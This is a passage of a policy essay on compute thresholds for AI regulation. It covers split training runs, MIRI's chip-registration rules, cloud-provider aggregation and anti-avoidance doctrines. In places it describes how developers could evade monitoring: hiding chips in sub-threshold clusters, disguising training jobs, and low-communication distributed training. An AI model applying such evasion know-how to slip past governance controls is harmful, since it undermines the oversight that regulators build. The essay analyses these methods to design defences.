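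David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, criticized the draft as too broad, predicting that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

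The June framework partly answers Sacks. It would not cover a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending, however much compute the start-up used. Small companies are exempt mainly because of the money test, so the compute threshold can be low. But as the industry grows, many more companies may spend over $1 billion on research.

### Counting chips in a draft treaty

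The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would halt the development of such AI until it could be done safely. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. It also requires countries to register and monitor groups of AI chips so that the limits can be enforced.

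The draft requires registration for a group of chips if its combined computing capacity exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. It counts chips as one group if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their host machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition depends on what the chips do, so it covers machines on different continents that are training one model. The draft does not require proof that anyone intended to avoid registration.

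MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why that wasn't enough. An evader could hide thousands of chips in small groups, each below the limit, and train one model across them over ordinary internet connections. The draft already prohibited this, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny any link to the others, and the inspectors would have to prove it.

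In April 2026, MIRI therefore added a second measure to the definition. A group now also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The older A100, for example, runs at 312 trillion operations per second and comes in a version with 80 gigabytes of memory. The computing limit of 15,840 trillion operations per second allows 50 of these in one unregistered group, but the memory limit allows only 16. An evader using them would need about three times as many groups to hide the same number of chips.

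MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and requires five times as many groups. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so the exact figures are uncertain. The approach is still sensible, because inspectors can establish how much memory a group of chips has by looking at them, which is far easier than proving what the owner was using them for.

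### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and that some had used well below that amount. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported the statement the next day. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training.

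For a threshold of 10^26, this matters more than any gap in the counting rule. If all of a model's stages together come to 8 × 10^25, adding them up can't bring it over the threshold, and its developer has no reason to split the run. The California law still covers Anthropic if even one of its models is large enough, but the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones.

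Anthropic has not said which of its models used more than 10^26 operations in training. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models did and that several Opus models did not. It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data or train teacher models. The EU's wording includes synthetic data generation, so the same model could have a higher total under EU rules than in a company's own figures.

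McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. In Nesov's hypothetical example, a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If new methods were three times as efficient, a developer could match it with 10^26 FLOP, and a second threefold improvement would cut that to about 3.3 × 10^25. Better algorithms therefore let very capable models stay below a fixed compute threshold, while cheaper chips bring more developers over it.

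McCandlish said that a compute threshold of 10^26 had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He repeated Anthropic's call for 10^25 and expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors, though the revenue test would matter more to a small rival than the compute threshold would.

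A lower threshold would make the counting rule important again. A law with a 10^25 FLOP threshold would cover a single run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but if it counted each stage separately, it would not cover eight stages of 10^25 FLOP each. Ordinary updates would also be larger relative to the threshold, so a rule that added them up would cover more developers who were not trying to avoid it.

### Measures other than a model's training total

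Some researchers would measure something other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. Splitting a run into stages would not get round such a limit, because loss depends on the trained model, not on the number of stages. But pretraining loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so a developer could improve a model a great deal after the measurement.

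*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the compute a company spends on improving AI capabilities. Dividing one model's training into stages would not help a company avoid this limit, because every stage counts toward the same company total. Companies would instead have a reason to relabel their work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer to count too much rather than too little, and note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does.

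None of the main thresholds counts inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer its users. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that the EU Act and the revoked American order do not address inference. That is slightly too broad for the EU, which counts compute used to generate synthetic data, and generating that data means running a model. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model used much more compute on each answer. Adding up the stages of training would not close this gap, because the developer has not split the training.

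### Fixed rules without an avoidance test

| Text | What counts towards the total | Whose activity | Time limit | Clause on the reason for splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Training and synthetic data for one model | The provider and those acting for it | None stated | None |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Operations used to train a model | Not specified | None stated | None |
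| California Senate Bill 53 | The original run and later material modifications | The developer, with affiliates added only for revenue | None stated | None |
| Anthropic's June framework | "Training FLOP", undefined | The developer | None for compute, one year for money | None |
| MIRI's registration rule | Chips in one place, well connected or working together | Anyone's | Not applicable | None |

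All five use fixed rules. The EU and California texts mention intention, but only in relation to what the computation was for and how much the developer planned to use. No text makes it an offence to split a training run to avoid a threshold, and none lets an authority disregard a split because its main purpose was avoidance. The EU's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP comes closest to a general anti-avoidance rule, because it can apply to a developer who has stayed under the threshold. But the Commission has to show what the model can do, and the developer's reasons for staying under the threshold are irrelevant.

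## Applying the precedents to split training runs

Suppose again that a law requires the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to notify a regulator and publish a safety report, but does not specify whether compute from separate training stages is added together. A developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in four stages of 3 × 10^25, run in January, April, July and October. Each stage after the first starts from the weights saved by the previous one.

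### A purpose ban

Under a ban modelled on the cash law, prosecutors would have to prove that the developer knew about the duty and divided the training to avoid it. A planning document would make this easy, such as a budget for 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP with a note that no stage may pass 10^26. Without one, prosecutors would have to infer the purpose from the stages. MacPherson's deposits of just over $9,000 were strong evidence because they were so close to the reporting threshold. Stages at 30% of the compute threshold would be weaker evidence, because they are well below it and two stages would have been enough to stay under it.

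Stops and restarts are also weak evidence that a developer split a run to avoid a threshold. Hardware fails during long runs, so developers save the weights regularly and resume from them. A stop looks more suspicious if the developer left paid-for chips idle, then resumed with the same data and settings through a different company.

If the law already adds the stages together, as California's does, the developer gains nothing by splitting the training run. A developer who then fails to notify the regulator has broken the reporting duty, and a prosecutor need not ask why there were four stages. A separate ban on splitting runs to avoid the duty is useful only when the counting rule leaves out some of the compute, for instance because the developer handed the weights to a friendly company that did the rest of the training.

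### A fixed rule

A regulator applying a fixed rule would need to know which weights each stage started from and who controlled the company that ran it. If the rule had a time limit, the regulator would also need to know the date of each stage.

Inherited weights are better evidence of a connection than anything in the VAT cases, where officials had to rely on shared kitchens and tills. The July stage cannot begin without the weights file that the April stage produced, and a regulator with access to both stages can check that the weights match. A rule that added up every stage linked by inherited weights would give a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, regardless of why the developer split the run or how long it waited between stages.

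If four subsidiaries of the same company each run one stage, wording that covers affiliates is enough to add their compute together. If the companies are unrelated, the law also has to specify who must report, presumably whoever runs the stage that crosses the threshold. The law could require each earlier company to pass on a statement of the running total along with the weights, so that the reporting company knows it.

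Counting every small update would be burdensome. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that American rules count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that figure because fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, once it used 14.4% of the original compute. The April stage uses as much compute as the January one, so it would easily count. But a developer who trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it with another 1.3 × 10^25 would reach 1.03 × 10^26 without being covered. That gap is tolerable if the developer can use it only once, so the 15% should apply to all later rounds combined. Otherwise, the developer could fine-tune in several rounds, each below the 15% limit, and count none of them.

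A rule based on inherited weights also misses distillation, because the new model may start with fresh weights. Pistillo and Villalobos would have regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model, even if the reused model is below the threshold. With the full allowance, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^26. This would cover distillation, but it replaces a measured total with an assumed one, and a developer who had saved much less than tenfold could reasonably object.

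### The step tests

Under the binding commitment test, a court would combine the stages if the developer was already bound in January to run the others, perhaps by a contract to deliver the finished model to a customer. Reserving a year of computing time is weaker evidence, because the developer could have used the chips for something else.

The interdependence test depends on whether the January model was useful by itself. If the developer released it and customers paid for it, the later stages look like improvements to a finished product. If it stayed on a server until April, the developer probably wanted it only as a starting point.

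The end result test is met if the developer planned in January to reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, even if it chose to work in stages for good engineering reasons. The evidence could be a schedule, a budget or an order for electricity. Such documents should usually exist. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the EU's AI Act assumes developers allocate compute in advance and can therefore tell before training ends whether they will cross the threshold.

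### A GAAR-style clause

Under a clause modelled on a general anti-avoidance rule, dividing a training run into stages would be the arrangement, and avoiding the duty would be the benefit. The regulator would have to show that avoiding the duty was one of the main purposes of dividing the run.

Abuse of a compute threshold through split training runs should be easier to establish than abuse in most tax cases. Legislators use training compute to identify models that are likely to be very capable, and a model trained in split runs has had as much training as it would have had in a single run. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below a 10^26 threshold also wants to avoid the duty, but it has not abused the threshold, because it has accepted a model with less training.

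### Changing the facts

The approaches give different answers when the developer's reasons or plans change. The fixed rule in this table counts all stages that inherit weights.

| What the developer did | Purpose ban | Fixed rule | Step tests | GAAR-style clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned four stages to stay under the threshold | Covered, with proof of purpose | Covered | Covered | Covered, with proof of purpose |
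| Planned four stages for engineering reasons | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Decided on each stage only after the last one succeeded | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Planned three more stages after January, and divided those to avoid the duty | Uncertain | Covered | Probably not covered | Possibly covered |
| Planned four stages at separate sites for reliability | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

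Suppose the developer meant to stop after the January stage, liked the results and only then planned the other three. It did not intend in January to reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the end result test does not link the first stage to the rest. If a court starts the series in April, the remaining stages total only 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer is in the same position as the farmer who sold one field before planning to sell the others.

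Many plans fall in between. In January the developer may have set aside money for all four stages and intend to continue if the tests go well. Lord Oliver's test in *Craven v White* would protect a developer who could show that it might really have stopped. An American court would have to decide whether a conditional plan satisfied the end result test. Under either approach, the outcome could depend on how confident the engineers felt in January, even though their confidence doesn't affect how dangerous the October model is.

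A fixed rule avoids this problem, but it should not punish the developer for failing to report a plan it had not yet made. The duty to notify could begin when the developer decides to run the stage that will cross the threshold. In this example, the developer would still have to notify the regulator about the October stage before that stage began.

Developers may also split training across sites for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as to keep a run going if one site loses power or because one place can't supply enough electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and that Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. They put the power demand of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and expect the shortage of power to make multi-site training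 more common. A threshold for each model would count such a run in full, while a threshold for each data centre would miss it even if the developer wasn't trying to avoid regulation.

### Adding up compute at the cloud provider

Seferis and Fist propose, in effect, an automated aggregation rule. Cloud providers would add up each customer's work that might be training and flag large totals for inspection, regardless of why the customer had divided the work.

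The provider first classifies each job. If the customer declares a job to be training, the provider counts it as training. Otherwise, the provider compares three measurements with set limits: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and a job that reaches only one or two counts as "potentially training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for a single job, because a customer may be splitting one training run into many small jobs.

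The provider, or a central body with data from several providers, then adds up the compute of the customer's jobs over every period between the earliest job and the latest. It combines jobs that follow one another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, the customer gets the label "to-be-inspected".

The speed limit makes this method much quicker than waiting for the total to build up. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that anyone who stayed under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, which would be out of date by then. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives a limit of about 10^18 operations per second. If the four-stage developer finishes each stage in 25 days, it runs at about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, or 13 times the limit. The method would therefore flag it during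 the January stage, whereas a bank cannot tell from a customer's first $9,000 deposit that more will follow.

A limit that low would also flag many customers who are not training a frontier model. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed can perform 10^18 operations per second, and a company might rent that many to answer its users' questions. The running total has a similar problem, because it counts by customer instead of by model and has no expiry date. A company that trained eleven unrelated models with 10^25 operations each would exceed 10^26. An inspector would have to check whether any of the models had started from another's weights.

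Seferis and Fist would rather accept such false alarms than miss a dangerous training run, and they think the burden is bearable because so few companies can afford training on this scale. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist also co-wrote, is more cautious, warning that even a 5% error rate may be too high if providers report innocent customers to a regulator. The harm from a false alarm depends largely on what follows it. An innocent company can answer a request for records in a few hours. But if the provider cut off the company's access to chips before investigating, it would repeat the mistake IRS agents made when they seized money because of deposit patterns.

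The method depends on several assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- They can measure the work without reading a customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist say that providers already collect most of the data, but that sharing it is only partly in place and will require governments to cooperate. They support their method by reasoning through scenarios and have not tried it on real customers. They also note that the public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training.

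Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the method fails if providers cannot reliably recognise training that customers disguise. Their laboratory system recognised training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but it was less accurate in the hardest disguised cases. They tested it on machines with at most eight chips.

Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a frontier model at the same time with almost no communication between the parts, because providers could no longer tell from the data traffic which jobs belonged together. Earlier experiments had already reduced this traffic about 500-fold, though only for small models. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a detectable amount at frontier scale. Kryś and colleagues are more worried. They consider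 this kind of splitting much more feasible than it used to be, though they do not know whether anyone will try it. These techniques do not help the four-stage developer, because its stages run one after another and Seferis and Fist's method adds up successive jobs without looking at traffic.

### Do thresholds invite splitting?

Developers may have little reason to split a run that is only slightly too large. A developer who wants 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could stay below the law's 10^26 threshold by training with 9.9 × 10^25 instead, and would probably get a model nearly as good. A developer who wants 10^27 FLOP would give up most of the improvement by doing the same, and would have to split the run into at least eleven pieces to keep each below the threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* relies on this difference when it argues that tenfold jumps between generations of models discourage splitting.

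The argument has weakened since 2024. If Anthropic could advance the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, as its co-founder said, a developer does not always need a tenfold jump in compute to get a much better model.

Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, thinks they make avoidance easier. His Hyperdimensional article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of California's 2024 bill, discusses rules that would make data centres check the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of compute. Ball says such a rule gives anyone who wants to avoid the check "precise instructions for how to do so", since they only have to stay below that amount at each facility. He is not especially worried about the leading AI companies, which have good reasons besides avoidance to combine several sites, and he doubts that anyone could spread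 a frontier run across data centres owned by different companies.

Ball is right about a threshold that each facility applies by itself. But the published number helps an avoider much less if someone adds up compute across facilities. A developer can then stay under the threshold only by using less compute or by hiding some of it, and hiding compute is evasion, which carries the risk of being caught. Aggregation does not answer Ball's other objection, that any fixed number soon becomes outdated. Raising the threshold to spare small companies may exempt models as capable as the ones that first caused concern, because developers learn to do more with less compute.

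### How compute differs from money

Very few organisations can train a frontier model. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, counted fewer than a dozen that trained on the scale of 10^26 operations. They contrast this with finance, where customer checks cost firms in the United States and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022. An AI regulator could look into every flag, which would be impossible with cash reports. But a small industry also produces few court cases. Judges still disagree about what *Gregory* means, even though it was decided in 1935. If disputes about split training reach a court once in ten years, judges are unlikely to clarify a vague standard.

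Compute also leaves better records than cash, which can change hands many times before reaching a bank. A cloud provider bills for chips by the hour from the first day of training. *Governing Through the Cloud* says customers would find these billing records very difficult or impossible to alter, though they can give false names and addresses. The records are much less reassuring when the developer owns the data centre or has close financial ties to its owner, as many leading developers do. This is like a depositor owning the bank that must report the deposits. The developer and the data centre operator may both benefit from false figures, so *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends additional outside scrutiny and suggests protection for whistleblowers.

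A pattern of training stages is weaker evidence of purpose than a pattern of deposits. Some shopkeepers keep their deposits below $10,000 because of an insurance limit, but most people with a large amount of cash have no practical reason to divide it so carefully. Almost every AI developer has practical reasons to stop training, test the model, move it to another site or train it further. Inferring purpose from stages alone would therefore produce even more mistakes than the IRS made with deposits.

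The most important difference is that a late decision can repair less in AI regulation than in tax. If a tax authority wins a case years later, the taxpayer pays the tax with interest and the government has lost little. In *Deans Knight*, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2023 on deductions for 2009 to 2012. A regulator who discovered after eleven years that a developer had skipped its safety report could still impose a fine. But people would have been using the model all that time, and if the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies. Doctrines that reinterpret past events are therefore better suited to imposing penalties than to preventing harm. The duty to report has to take effect before the final stage, or at least before release.

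### Who should report and keep records

The developer knows which weights it used and what it plans to do next, while the cloud provider knows how many chips it supplied and for how long. A regulator needs information from both, because the provider cannot tell from its bills which jobs trained the same model, and the developer may leave something out.

The developer should therefore send a notice before any stage that will take the model over the threshold. For each large job, it could record:

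- the weights it started from and the weights it produced
- the compute used, with the method of calculation
- the dates, the sites and the company that ran the job
- the decision to go ahead, with the plans that existed at the time

The plans would not affect the count under a fixed rule. They would matter if a prosecutor accused the developer of hiding a stage, and they could clear a developer who had decided on each stage separately.

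Cloud providers can give an early warning. Heim and Egan suggest alerts when a customer reaches levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If one provider hosted all four stages, the total would pass 50% during the April stage and 80% during the July stage, before reaching the threshold in October. If four providers hosted one stage each, each would see only 30%, and none would issue an alert.

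Heim and Egan recommend that providers share information using a cryptographic technique that would reveal only whether a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. But a customer at 30% of the threshold is not near it, so this might still miss the four-stage developer. A central body that received reports of every job above a much lower limit, such as 10^24 operations, would catch that developer. The body would hold commercially sensitive information about many more companies and would need strong security. Providers would also have to find out who really owned each customer, as Heim and Egan recommend, because otherwise one person could appear in the records as four unrelated companies.

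The US government began to build such a system. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required developers to submit reports and cloud providers to check customers' identities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says the fate of both requirements became uncertain after President Trump revoked the order behind them. Kryś and colleagues complained in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with split training.

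Someone also has to check the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which data centre operators record the jobs they run. A data centre that all sides trust could repeat part of a declared job to confirm that it took place. For the four-stage developer, repeating a short part of the July training from the April weights would also help confirm that the July stage continued the April one.

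*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports on how each AI company uses all its compute. A company would divide the total into categories such as AI research, safety research and serving outside customers. Independent auditors would confirm that the compute they could see was used as the company claimed, and rule out compute they could not see. Lifland wants these reports mainly as a first step towards slowing AI development, and describes his confidence in the argument as medium.

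Such reports would help with aggregation because they start from a company's total computing capacity. An auditor who knows that a company's chips could have performed 5 × 10^26 operations in a year can ask about any operations the company has not accounted for. But a single figure for AI research would not show whether that compute went into one model or twenty, so the reports would also need to break it down by model and identify the weights each model started from.

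Compute outside the declared total is harder to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends encouraging whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining companies' finances, and setting memory and compute limits for groups of chips. These methods resemble ordinary tax enforcement more than the totals a bank's computer adds up automatically.

### Advance rulings

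Even a clear counting rule leaves some cases uncertain. A developer might replace half of a model's parameters and ask whether the result is still the same model, or train a new model partly on an old one's outputs. Developers should be able to ask the regulator about such cases before spending millions of dollars on the next stage. The cloud provider should not decide them, because it earns money if the training goes ahead.

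As with Ana's fertiliser, a ruling should depend on facts that someone can check afterwards. The regulator could agree that a planned model counts as new if the developer starts from fresh weights, uses no outputs from its earlier models and stays below 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It could later use training logs and bills to check whether the developer met these conditions.

A developer that had to wait six months for a ruling could have finished a typical frontier run in that time. One solution is to let the developer start at once if it treats the model as covered until the ruling arrives. It might send a notice that turns out to be unnecessary, but it would lose no training time, and the regulator would know about the run from the beginning.
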